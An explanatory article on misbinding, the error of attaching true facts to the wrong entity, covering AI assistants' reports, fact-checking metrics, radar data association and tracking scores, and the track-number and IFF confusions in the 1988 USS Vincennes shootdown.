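# When AI assistants attach facts to the wrong entity

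## What does it mean to attach a fact to the wrong entity?

Misbinding is the error of attaching a fact to something other than the thing it is true of. It can happen wherever a person or a machine handles several similar things at once, on a radar screen or in a database, and it happens in the output of AI assistants that read documents and sensor data and report on them to people. A harbour master might receive this from such an assistant:

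> Two ships are waiting outside the port. The *Halden*, carrying grain, has a fire in the engine room. The *Corvina*, carrying fuel oil, needs a pilot.

Suppose the fire is actually aboard the *Corvina* and the *Halden* needs the pilot. Both ships exist, their cargoes are reported correctly, one is on fire, and the other needs a pilot. The only error is that the fire and the need for a pilot are attached to the wrong ships. A harbour master who acts on the report will send the fire tug to the *Halden*, which is carrying grain, and put a pilot aboard the *Corvina*, a tanker that is on fire.

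An *entity* is a particular thing that facts can be about, such as a person, an aircraft, a building, a file, an event or a software agent. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) define an entity more narrowly, as a real-world object that a proper noun can denote, and distinguish it from its mentions, the places where a text refers to it. The wider definition suits assistants better because they often report on things without proper names, such as the older of two files or the third of five software agents. The *referent* of a name, number or description is the entity it picks out on a given occasion. "The captain" has one referent aboard the *Halden* and another aboard the *Corvina*. How a word comes to attach to a particular object is one of the central questions about reference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but one can tell that a word has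 been attached to the wrong object without answering that question.

A *binding* links a fact or attribute to one entity rather than another. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, give a minimal example. A model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and must then answer which city Bob lives in. Information about the two capitals is not enough, because the model also has to link Bob to Thailand. It cannot have learned that link in training, since the pairing exists only in the passage. Psychologists have long studied the same problem in human perception, where people must match a feature to one object and not to its neighbour. People also make binding errors. When Anne Treisman and a colleague flashed coloured shapes at volunteers for 200 milliseconds, some reported a small green triangle where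 there had been a small green circle.

### Fabrication and misclassification

A little notation makes the contrast with other errors exact. Let the world hold a set *W* of true pairs (entity, attribute), and let a report be another set *R* of such pairs. For the two ships, leaving out the cargoes:

*W* = {(Halden, needs a pilot), (Corvina, engine fire)}

*R* = {(Halden, engine fire), (Corvina, needs a pilot)}

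Every entity and attribute in *R* also occurs in *W*, but the two sets have no pair in common. The number of possible errors of this kind grows quickly with the number of entities. There are 5! = 120 ways to match five ships with five different attributes, one each, and 119 of them contain wrong pairs even though every ship and attribute is real.

A false pair (*e*, *a*) is a misbinding when *a* is true of some other entity *e*′. It is a *fabrication* when *a* is true of nothing in *W* (no ship off the port is on fire) or when *e* does not exist (there is no *Halden*). *HAD* (2025), which classifies false statements by language models, reserves the label "fabricated entity" for cases where *e* does not exist.

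*Misclassification* is harder to separate from misbinding. A system misclassifies when it has the right object but gives it the wrong category, as when a lookout studies the *Corvina* and writes down "car carrier". If a real car carrier is nearby, the same false pair could have come from a misbinding, in which somebody read the other ship correctly but recorded the result under the *Corvina*. The pairs alone do not show which ship the evidence came from, so telling the two errors apart takes *provenance*, a record of which source and which identifier each fact came from.

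Accuracy scores don't show how many of a model's errors come from attaching a fact to the wrong entity. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed seven vision-language models photographs of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars, and asked about their colours and positions. They counted a wrong answer as a misbinding if it matched another object in the photograph, and as a hallucination if it matched none. Gemini-3.5-Flash and Qwen3-VL-Plus both answered about four questions in five correctly, but misbinding made up 29% of Gemini's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's.

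Under this rule, however, a model that mistakes a dark blue car for a black one counts as misbinding if there is a black car in the same row. Xu and colleagues chose clearly distinguishable colours to limit this problem. They also found that about 80% of the misbound answers came from an adjacent object, which they interpret as competition between neighbouring objects rather than guessing. This is some evidence for their interpretation, but it is weaker than the 80% figure suggests. Most of their groups contain only three objects, and across the group sizes they used, a wrong source picked at random would be adjacent about 60% of the time.

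### Four kinds of misbinding

In a *swap*, two entities exchange labels or attributes, as when a waiter gives two diners each other's plates. The report on the *Halden* and the *Corvina* is a swap. In a *merge*, facts about two entities are combined as if they were about one. For example, a father and son share a name, and the bank's file on the son includes the father's debts. An AI system that confused a musician with a convicted man made this kind of error. A reader who knows either entity in a swap may notice the error, because both appear with something false attached. A merge can be harder to notice because the reader sees only one person, with a longer history.

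A *stale reference* is a label or record still in use after the thing it stood for has changed, or after somebody has given the label to something else. Unlike other kinds of wrong attachment, it was correct when it was made. A common example is a saved phone number that now belongs to a stranger. In 1988, a track number that had passed from one aircraft to another added to the confusion aboard the USS *Vincennes* before its crew shot down an Iranian airliner.

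In a *wrong pick*, the assistant resolves an ambiguous reference to the wrong candidate. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) give the example of an assistant that is asked to "email Alex about the launch" and chooses the right tool but writes to the wrong Alex. They call a reference ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible given the instruction and everything in the systems the assistant can search. If none of that information singles out one Alex, they count any email to a particular Alex as unsafe, even though a guess between two would be right half the time.

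One kind of error can lead to another. For example, a wrong pick becomes a merge when an assistant picks the wrong Alex and then copies what it finds into the right Alex's file.

### From source to overseer

News of the fire reaches the harbour master in several steps. Somebody aboard the *Corvina* makes a radio call, which is the source. Software transcribes the call and files the transcript under a ship, creating a record. A language model reads that record along with many others and writes a summary. The harbour master is the *overseer*, the person who decides or supervises based on what an AI system reports. Any of these steps can break the link between the fire and the *Corvina*.

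When a fact is stored in a record, the usual danger is a key that doesn't identify the entity well enough. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), a tool that builds databases of facts out of language models, gives every entity an identifier, a description and a list of aliases, because a database that files entities by name alone merges those that share a name. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives an example of such a false merge between two women named Eleonora Gonzaga who lived a century apart, one of them the wife of the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II. Entities with different names can also be merged by mistake. The same work lists a false merge of GSettings and dconf, two pieces of Linux software, one of which typically stores data for the other, whereas "MBTA" and "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" are one entity and should be merged.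 A builder can require more similarity before allowing a merge, and *GPTKB Studio* has a slider for this, but a stricter setting leaves more duplicates. For the harbour master, a duplicate could mean that one entry records a burning ship while its cargo of fuel oil is listed in another entry that appears to describe a different ship.

The next break can occur inside the model. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, lists of eight entities with one obligation each, and asked for the obligation of one entity. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activations. For the 14 models that made enough errors to study, the probe recovered the correct obligation in a median of 29% of the questions they got wrong, against 12.5% for a random choice among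 the eight. The models therefore gave wrong answers from correct input, in some cases even when their activations contained the right pairing. The task is artificial and the margin is modest. The result shows where a link can break, but not how often this happens in real reports.

Summarising introduces further errors because a summary drops many of the words that linked facts to entities and replaces names with "the vessel" or "she". *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for grading summaries of conversations, lists speaker misattribution as a separate error. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) covers sentences that models write from database records, and has one label for unsupported information and another for a wrong entity or value. A single error can fit both labels, because replacing the entity may leave the claim unsupported.

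Finally, even a correct summary can lead an overseer to attach a fact to the wrong entity, as when a harbour master reads about "the tanker" with a different tanker in mind. Delay can cause the same error. Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, gives a hypothetical example from combat identification, the task of deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, and what kind of object it is. Evidence correctly marks one *track*, a tracking system's running estimate of a single target's position and motion, as an adversary's, but the track then becomes impossible to tell from a civilian's. An operator who does not know this keeps trusting the evidence, perhaps with catastrophic results.

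Early errors are the worst, because every later step can work correctly and still pass them on. If the software files the radio call under the *Halden*, a model that makes no mistakes of its own will still summarize a fire aboard the *Halden*, and anyone who checks the summary against the record will find that they agree.

### Why a misbound report passes a check

Looking for each of a report's facts in the sources, though a natural check, tests only whether (*e*′, *a*) is in *W* for *some* entity *e*′. It would confirm that the radio log contains an engine-room fire and that a ship needs a pilot, but not which ship each fact belongs to. The report made the stronger claim that (*e*, *a*) is in *W* for one particular entity *e*.

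Philosophers call the same structure misidentification. *Immunity to wh-misidentification* (McGlynn, 2020) adopts James Pryor's account, in which a person has good grounds for judging that *b* is F, wrongly believes that *a* is *b*, and concludes that *a* is F. In Pryor's example, an observer sees a man in a blue coat carrying a gun and takes him for Sam. If the observer learns that the man is not Sam, they no longer have grounds for believing "Sam has a gun", but they still have grounds for believing "somebody has a gun", which is the only one of the two claims that the existence check tests.

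McGlynn describes an observer who mistakes a lookalike for Lisa and judges that Lisa sees a barn. Lisa happens to be looking at a barn at that moment, so the pair is true by luck and is not a misbinding. A count of false pairs will therefore understate how often a system confuses one entity with another.

Checking the fact and the entity together, by searching the log for a fire aboard the *Halden* instead of any fire, catches the swap but does not help when two entities share a name. Chiang and Lee's main example is a biography of "Dick Hanley" by Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, which combines a swimmer's birth in 1936 with the death in 1970 of a man from American football. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The biography scores 100% because each claim is true of a man named Dick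 Hanley.

A biography of "John Hemming" that combined facts about three men also scored 100%. The score fell to 71% when Chiang and Lee required a single man's page to support all the claims that a reader would take to be about one man. Citations do not solve the problem, because each can lead to a genuine page that supports its sentence. The models in these examples are old, but a better model does not fix the problem, because the flaw is in the method of checking.

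Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, found that automatic checkers have a similar weakness with the order of events. They rearranged true statements into misleading stories and tested whether the checkers could tell these from faithful summaries. FActScore scored 50.45, where guessing would score 50. Their test does not involve identity, but the cause is much the same, since checking facts one at a time misses the relations between them.

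### How far the comparison with radar goes

Radar tracking and combat identification are useful to compare with AI assistants because their engineers had to separate these errors and measure each one. A tracking system gives each track a number, and people attach identity and other facts to that number. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003), a US military method for judging a shared picture of the air, has separate scores for spurious tracks, correct identification and continuity. Spurious tracks correspond to no object, and continuity suffers when an object's track number changes, for instance because two confused objects have swapped tracks. The three scores correspond fairly well to fabrication, misclassification and misbinding. Continuity can't be scored at a single instant, because just after a swap every object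 can still have a track in the right place, and the error shows only in the history. The comparison is weaker in other ways because a tracker estimates positions under known physics, while an assistant reads text. When one track drops out and another appears, Farrell first tests whether a single object could have made the journey, which removes many false links before considering identity. An assistant has no such physical test to stop it from attributing one ship's fire to another. Farrell can also infer that if one of two crossed tracks proves to be civilian, the other must be the adversary, but only because exactly two known objects went into the crossing. A search for "Alex" seldom comes with that guarantee. Radar can suggest what to measure in a language model, but the rate of track swaps is not evidence about the rate of misbound facts in text, and a remedy that depends on physics may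 have no counterpart there.

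## How does a tracking system come to swap two targets?

A radar echo gives a target's position but doesn't identify the target. Every few seconds, a tracking system receives new positions and has to match them to existing tracks, a step engineers call *data association*. If two targets are close together, the system may match each track to the other target's echo. The tracks have then swapped targets, and every fact filed under their track numbers is attached to the wrong object.

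### From one scan to the next

Most trackers repeat four steps at each scan. First, they predict where each target should be, usually assuming that it has kept its speed and heading. Second, they rule out measurements too far from a prediction to be plausible, which is called gating. The tracker in *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (Khosravi, Ventura and Basiri, 2026) uses a typical gate. It squares the distance between measurement and prediction, scales it by the expected error, and drops the pair if the result exceeds a statistical threshold. Third, trackers assign the remaining measurements to tracks, which is called association. Finally, they update each track by moving it part of the way from its predicted position towards its measurement. The more precise the sensor is relative to the prediction, the further the track moves.

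Some echoes come from rain or buildings, and some targets return no echo. To keep the problem manageable, most trackers assume that each target produces at most one measurement per scan and that each measurement comes from at most one target, as Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking*. A measurement that fits no existing track may start a new one.

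The simplest way to associate echoes with tracks is the greedy method, which matches the closest pair first. Suppose the tracker predicts track A at 10 kilometres from the radar and track B at 11, and echoes arrive at 10.6 and 12.5. The echo at 10.6 is closest to B, so the method assigns it to B and the echo at 12.5 to A. The squared errors add up to 6.41. Assigning the nearer echo to A and the farther one to B reduces the sum to 2.61. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the lowest total cost without trying them all. It avoids the greedy method's mistakes, but it also makes a *hard assignment*, which means it keeps one pairing and discards the rest.

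### A close call between two tracks

The best pairing may be only slightly better than the next. Let the tracker again predict A at 10.0 and B at 11.0, with an error variance of 1, and let the echoes arrive at 10.2 and 10.9. The straight pairing gives 10.2 to A and 10.9 to B. Its summed squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The swapped pairing gives 10.9 to A and 10.2 to B, for a sum of 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45. If the errors follow a normal distribution, both echoes come from the two targets, and neither pairing was more likely beforehand, then

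*P*(straight) = e^(−0.05/2) / (e^(−0.05/2) + e^(−1.45/2)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.7)) ≈ 0.67

The straight pairing has about one twenty-ninth of the other pairing's squared error, but it is only twice as probable. Both pairings fit well, since even errors of 0.8 and 0.9 are ordinary when the standard deviation is 1.

For two targets on a line, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the straight pairing equals the gap between the predictions times the gap between the measurements, divided by the error variance. Here that is 1.0 × 0.7 / 1 = 0.7. With both gaps at 3 kilometres it would be 9, and the odds would be about 8,000 to 1. The pairing therefore quickly becomes ambiguous as targets approach each other, and a tracker that almost never errs when targets are far apart can be close to guessing when they fly in tight formation.

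### What happens to the other third

A hard assignment picks the straight pairing and discards the alternative, which has a third of the probability. The tracker then processes the next scan as if the chosen pairing were certain. Two widely used families of algorithms keep more of the ambiguity, in different ways.

*Joint probabilistic data association*, or JPDA, works out the probability of every feasible pairing and updates each track with a weighted average of the measurements in its gate. In the example, A's average is 0.67 × 10.2 + 0.33 × 10.9 = 10.43, and B's is 10.67. The tracker also widens its stated uncertainty about both positions. No single wrong pairing does much damage, but echoes that arrived 0.7 kilometres apart now pull the tracks towards points only 0.24 kilometres apart. If the targets fly side by side for long enough, their tracks can merge and become indistinguishable,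 an effect that Kropfreiter and colleagues call coalescence. When the targets separate again, either track may follow either target.

*Multiple-hypothesis tracking* (MHT) postpones the choice. It keeps competing association histories over several scans and then selects the most probable one. Suppose the next few echoes are four times as likely under the swapped pairing, perhaps because the straight pairing would require both aircraft to have turned sharply. The odds move from two to one for the straight pairing to two to one against it. MHT can then switch to the swapped pairing, but a tracker that made a hard assignment can't, because it kept only one history.

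MHT has the opposite problem, repulsion, in which the tracks of close targets drift further apart than the targets are. A simple case shows why. If two targets are at the same point and the tracker always assigns the lower reading to A and the higher to B, random error with a variance of 1 square kilometre will separate the readings by an average of 1.13 kilometres. Kropfreiter and colleagues also tested a newer approach, belief propagation, which approximates JPDA's averaging by passing messages between targets and measurements. In four simulated scenarios, it showed no repulsion and much less coalescence than JPDA.

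Ten targets in one another's gates allow 10!, or about 3.6 million, one-to-one pairings in a single scan, before counting missed and false echoes. Keeping them all would take too much computation, so practical trackers discard most of them. The standard version of the tracker in Fontana, García-Fernández and Maskell (2022), *Data-driven clustering and Bernoulli merging for the Poisson multi-Bernoulli mixture filter*, keeps at most 200 hypotheses about the whole scene and drops any with a weight below one in ten thousand. In a crowded scene, it may drop the true history.

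### Good positions, wrong names

After a swap, both tracks can still show accurate positions, and later echoes may not reveal the error, especially if the two aircraft fly at similar speeds and each could plausibly have flown either path.

Suppose a controller knew before the encounter that track A was following the airliner. Afterwards, the measurements support only a 0.67 probability that it still is. A tracker that makes hard assignments doesn't keep this probability, so it continues to display "airliner" beside A without showing that the label may now be wrong.

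New evidence can restore some of the lost confidence. A transponder is a radio on the aircraft that answers a query with a code, and military systems use such replies for *identification friend or foe*, or IFF. Suppose a transponder reading is right 90% of the time and indicates that A is the airliner. The probability that A is the airliner then rises from about two-thirds to about 0.95. If the reading instead indicates B, it falls to about 0.18. Both results assume that the reply came from the aircraft being tracked, which has not always been true in real engagements.

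If a system still treats A's identity as certain, a contrary transponder reading cannot correct it, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged whatever the evidence. The system then mistakes evidence of the swap for a transponder fault.

Confidence also falls with each encounter. If the same two aircraft meet a second time, just as ambiguously and with no new identification in between, the probability that A is the airliner falls to 0.56. After a third such meeting, it is 0.52. By then the original identification is nearly useless, even though the tracker may have tracked both aircraft continuously.

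A full account of identity needs a probability for every way of matching tracks to identities, which comes to 3.6 million probabilities for ten targets. *State-Space Abstractions for Probabilistic Inference* (2018) reviews one compact alternative, a table with a score for each combination of track and identity, which needs only 100 entries. An observation that identifies a track raises the score for that combination, and when two tracks mix, the table gives them equal scores. This approach works best when there is little uncertainty about the matching, while a competing method based on Fourier transforms works better when there is a lot.

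Measurements other than position can prevent some swaps, but only to the extent that the targets differ in them. *A Hybrid Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filter With Amplitude For Tracking Fluctuating Targets* (2022) reports simulations in which a tracker that used position alone swapped two targets where their paths crossed, so the second half of each track belonged to the other target. Versions that also used echo strength, with a known or estimated signal level for each target, did not swap them. Another version used echo strength but treated any given strength as equally likely from either target, and it also swapped them.

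### How hypotheses mix after a close approach

Suppose two targets come close together, then one leaves north and the other south. In a tracker that keeps several hypotheses, track A now has some of its probability on the northern target and the rest on the southern one, and so does track B. The longer the targets stay together, the more the labels mix. *A track-before-detect labelled multi-Bernoulli particle filter with label switching* (2016) describes a filter designed to handle this mixing.

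Fontana and colleagues use the mixing to save computation. Their program collects the hypotheses near the northern target under one track number and those near the southern target under the other. The overall estimate of where targets are stays the same because it does not depend on which number goes with which hypothesis. In their largest simulation, with about a thousand targets, this step cut the running time from 212.5 to 198.7 seconds. The error was almost the same, 37.08 against 36.84.

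However, the error score they used, GOSPA, combines position errors, missed targets and false targets, with no term for identity. The rearrangement does not harm the locating or counting of targets, but someone who wrote "airliner" beside a track number before the crossing can no longer rely on that number to identify the airliner.

Looking at each moment separately can lose the same information. *Multiple target tracking based on sets of trajectories* (2016) gives an example in which the positions of two targets are known at every time step, but the two ways of labelling them *a* and *b* are always equally likely. Joining up the labels from one step to the next can then produce many different sets of paths through the same points. Recovering how the targets moved requires probabilities for the whole sequence.

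### Scoring identity

Researchers who track people and vehicles in video have had to decide how much an identity error should count. For years their main score was MOTA, multi-object tracking accuracy. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, give its formula:

MOTA = 1 − (misses + false detections + identity switches) / (true object positions)

An *identity switch* occurs when a correctly detected object has a different track number from the one it had when last detected. The switch lowers multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) only once, in the frame where the number changes, even if the wrong number then stays on the object for an hour.

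Switches are also rare compared with misses. Feng, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *SAMOT*, examined published trackers with MOTA scores of at least 48% on MOT17, a standard set of pedestrian videos. The trackers averaged about 3,100 switches, 22,600 false detections and 248,700 misses. Eliminating every switch would have raised MOTA by no more than 0.552 percentage points, so a developer who wanted a higher score had little reason to work on identity.

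IDF1 gives identity more weight than MOTA does. MOTA matches objects and tracks frame by frame, while IDF1 pairs each object's whole path with at most one whole track and measures how many detections agree with that pairing. IDF1 therefore reflects long-term tracking, as Dendorfer, Ošep and colleagues (2020) point out in *MOTChallenge*. HOTA, which Luiten and colleagues proposed, is the geometric mean of a detection score and an association score, averaged over 19 levels of strictness about position. For each correct detection, the association score takes all the frames in which its object or its track appears and calculates the fraction in which the two coincide.

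A small calculation shows how the scores behave. Two objects appear in 100 frames each, and the tracker gets every position exactly right.

| What happens | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Names right at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Swap halfway, never corrected | 2 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Swap for the last 10 frames | 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.86 | No |
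| Swap for 10 frames, then corrected | 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Yes |

A tracker that corrects a swap gets a lower MOTA score than one that never does, because swapping back adds two more switches. Feng and colleagues object to the switch count for this reason, and also because a tracker that reports nothing has a perfect count of zero. IDF1 and HOTA do better, but they average over the whole recording, so a ten-frame swap gets the same score whether the tracker has corrected it or it is still on the screen at the end. None of the three scores captures that difference, which matters most to someone about to act on a label.

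Researchers disagree about how much identity should matter. Luiten and colleagues suggest that surveillance should prioritize finding every object, whereas Feng and colleagues want more emphasis on identity in long-term surveillance. The answer depends on how people use the output. Swaps don't affect a count of people in a square, but they matter when the task is to follow one of them.

HOTA's association score also separates two faults that a switch count lumps together. Its recall part falls when one object gets several track numbers, and its precision part falls when one track number covers several objects. Only the second fault puts facts about two objects in one file. A swap lowers both parts.

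### Two tests from 2026

Khosravi and colleagues compared hard assignment with JPDA for drones tracked by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A small drone 10 to 25 metres away typically returned only one or two points per scan. They tested detection on real flights but tracking in a simulator, because satellite positioning could not reliably distinguish drones within about two metres of each other. The four simulated scenarios were gaps in detection, repeated crossings, well-separated drones, and occasional close passes. They ran each scenario with three detector settings and both association methods, for a total of 24 combinations.

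| Scenario | Switches, hard | Switches, JPDA | MOTA, hard | MOTA, JPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection gaps | 5.3 | 0 | 0.627 | 0.610 |
| Repeated crossings | 11.3 | 6.3 | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| Well separated | 0 | 0 | 0.528 | 0.527 |
| Occasional close passes | 1.0 | 0 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

Averaged over the four scenarios, JPDA cut identity switches by 64%, from 4.4 to 1.6, while the typical position error rose by 1.5%, from 0.676 to 0.686 metres. Average MOTA fell by only 0.003, from 0.573 to 0.570, but this average combines larger changes that partly cancel out, including a loss of 0.024 in the crossings and a gain of 0.032 in the occasional close passes. Well-separated drones had no switches, which supports the explanation that close approaches and gaps cause them. In the crossings, where identity was hardest to keep, JPDA still made more than half as many switches as hard assignment.

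Another obstacle is that two targets can share the same nearest detection. In *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals*, Gurung and Sathananthan (2026) emulated a 5G base station that uses a phone's transmissions as a radar signal. They tracked three drones with it, repeating one set of flight paths with ten different patterns of random noise. Two drones shared the same nearest detection in 74% of the measurement intervals. Each drone should have kept one track number throughout, but the average was 1.30 per drone.

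Their tracker already weighted all the detections in a track's gate by probability, but it treated each track separately. Replaying the same detections with JPDA, which considers the tracks together, changed the average from 1.30 to 1.40 numbers per drone and switches per run from 3.00 to 2.30. Neither change was distinguishable from noise (*p* = 0.72 and 0.66). JPDA did increase the share of the drones' flight that the tracker covered, from 42% to 50%.

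The replays also showed that the tracker never dropped a confirmed track, so the extra numbers came from new tracks it created while an old one was still following the same drone. An existing track normally blocks new ones nearby, and Gurung and Sathananthan doubled the width of that blocked zone from two to four times the association gate. The average fell from 1.30 numbers per drone to the ideal of 1.00, although with ten runs the evidence is only suggestive (*p* = 0.06). When they changed one drone's heading so that it stayed close in bearing to another, the wider zone reduced the average from 2.30 to 1.90 (*p* = 0.016), and JPDA reduced it to 1.97 (*p* = 0.039). Widening the zone therefore helped more consistently than JPDA, but its advantage on the harder heading was slight.

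Blocking new tracks may leave a second drone near the first without a track. Coverage fell by two to three percentage points, mostly for the two drones with the weakest echoes. An earlier rule had instead let a new track start if its elevation differed enough from the old one's. It raised coverage from 42% to 58%, but it also raised switches from 3.0 to 11.2 per run. Gurung and Sathananthan tried thresholds from 4 to 32 degrees, but each gain of about two percentage points in coverage still added a switch. They turned the rule off, reasoning that a command system can't use a track that changes its number eleven times in one flight.

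The two results are compatible. Khosravi and colleagues started from hard assignment and counted switches that arose mainly from close passes and gaps, which averaging can reduce. Gurung and Sathananthan started from a tracker that already averaged, and its main fault was giving one drone two numbers at once. Both tests simulated only a few drones, and the effects may differ in size in other settings. The LiDAR comparison also gives no measure of variation between repeated runs, which can matter a great deal when counts are this small. In a separate comparison of two ways to handle altitude, Gurung and Sathananthan reported a clear improvement in identity after five runs, then withdrew the claim when the improvement disappeared with ten.

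## What has happened when commanders were given facts about the wrong object?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas towards Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to establish that the radar had followed the airliner correctly from the runway until the missiles hit, and that the airliner had been climbing throughout. The mistakes were in what people linked to the track. An operator attributed a radio code to the airliner that another aircraft had probably sent. The captain, by his own later account, then asked about the airliner using a track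 number that had been reassigned to a US Navy jet.

### A military code from another aircraft

An aircraft's transponder can answer an IFF query in one or more modes. Mode II was for military codes, while any aircraft could reply in Mode III. Fogarty thought only the encrypted Mode IV could settle an aircraft's identity by itself. Flight 655 replied in Mode III throughout, using code 6760, which the Bandar Abbas tower had given it. The crew of the *Vincennes* had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used code 1100 in Mode II.

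A code is useful only once someone works out which aircraft sent it, and distance is one of the main clues. Replies from farther away take longer to arrive, so an operator can set a *range gate*, a window of distance, and see only the replies that come from inside it. The *Vincennes* could query aircraft in two ways. Its main computer queried nearby tracks automatically once a minute and filed each reply under a track number. An operator could also query an aircraft by hand through a separate unit, but the computer did not always match those replies to a track. When the operator selected an aircraft on the screen, the separate unit's range gate did not follow it, so he had to move the gate himself.

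According to Fogarty, the identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. At the speeds recorded on the tapes, the airliner flew roughly six to eight nautical miles in that time, while the gate stayed near the airfield, which the Iranian air force shared with civilian traffic. Atmospheric conditions that day could carry radio signals unusually far along the surface, so a reply from a military aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. At about 06:50 Greenwich time, the supervisor reported Mode II, code 1100, and a possible F-14. He also misremembered the airliner's Mode III code as 6675.

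In the terms used for the two ships earlier, this was a merge, because replies from two aircraft went into one description:

*W* = {(airliner, Mode III reply), (military aircraft, Mode II reply)}

*R* = {(airliner, Mode III reply), (airliner, Mode II reply)}

The misclassification came afterwards. Given a Mode II reply of 1100, "F-14" was a reasonable conclusion, but about whichever aircraft had sent the reply.

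The tapes are good evidence that the code did not belong to the airliner. They contain no Mode II reply from it, and another operator who queried it again after the report got only Mode III. The sender is much less certain. Fogarty stated the mix-up as a fact but allowed that the sender could have been a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, called a military aircraft on the ground a plausible source that nobody could verify, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a possibility. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), by the director of the Navy's history office, names an F-14 on the ground as the most likely sender, but the 1988 findings do not single out an F-14. If a parked transport sent the code, the crew were wrong about what type of aircraft sent it as well as which one.

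Within about a minute, an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on a large display, and the ship had reported an inbound F-14 to its superiors. People who saw the tag did not see that it was based on a single reply, so they could not judge how weak the evidence was. One sailor looked for a civilian flight matching the contact and found none. Cox blames this on the dim light in the control room, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and Flight 655's departure 27 minutes late.

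The misidentification also made the ship's radio warnings less clear. Some addressed an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had good reason to think they were meant for someone else. Others gave a course, speed and altitude, which he would have had to compare with his instruments during a busy climb. According to the Navy's report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, cited in a U.S. Naval Institute article, he could have mistaken all but one of the warnings for messages to another aircraft. The frigate USS *Sides* sent the one clear warning about 40 seconds before the launch. By Fogarty's timeline, it gave the aircraft's transponder code as well as its position. Nobody knows whether the pilot's radio was tuned to receive any of the warnings.

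### Track 4474

American and allied ships in the area shared their tracks over a data link called Link 11. This required common track numbers, which each ship took from its own block. Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), lists the blocks as 4400 to 4576 for the *Vincennes*, 3400 to 3576 for the *Sides* and 6400 to 6576 for the British destroyer HMS *Manchester*.

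The *Vincennes* and the *Sides* both picked up the airliner just after take-off. The *Vincennes* gave it the number 4474. The *Sides*, using numbers from outside its block, gave it 4130, briefly lost the link, and then gave it 4131. The *Vincennes*' computer correctly matched 4474 and 4131 as the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474. The system had no alert to tell operators that the number had changed, though one of them remembered noticing the change.

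Fogarty's timeline gives the rest, here in Greenwich time and nautical miles:

| Time | Airliner | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 ft | *Vincennes* reports it over the link as 4474 |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | *Sides* reports it as 4131; *Vincennes* adopts 4131 and drops 4474 |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | Supervisor reports the military code; crew label 4131 an F-14 |
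| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | *Vincennes* says it will fire at 20 miles; *Manchester* sends out 4474 as a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 ft | Captain holds fire; an operator calls up 4474 for five seconds |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | In the last seconds of this minute, reports of falling altitude begin |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,400 ft | Captain turns the firing key |
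| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | First missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the *Vincennes*, gave Dotterway an account of how the two aircraft were confused. The destroyer USS *Spruance* had given the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet, and the *Manchester* passed it on. As the airliner neared 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Neither he nor the operator who typed the number into a keypad knew that it no longer referred to the airliner. The operator got the A-6's data, and Rogers was told that the contact was at 12,000 feet and descending, at 459 knots.

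If this is what happened, Rogers had the right aircraft in mind but used a stale reference, a number that had been correct a few minutes earlier. Typing the number brought up whichever aircraft held it at that moment, whereas selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen would have brought up the airliner whatever its number was. The computer also kept an internal number for the airliner that stayed the same from first detection to impact, but operators could not see it.

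### How good is the evidence for the track-number account?

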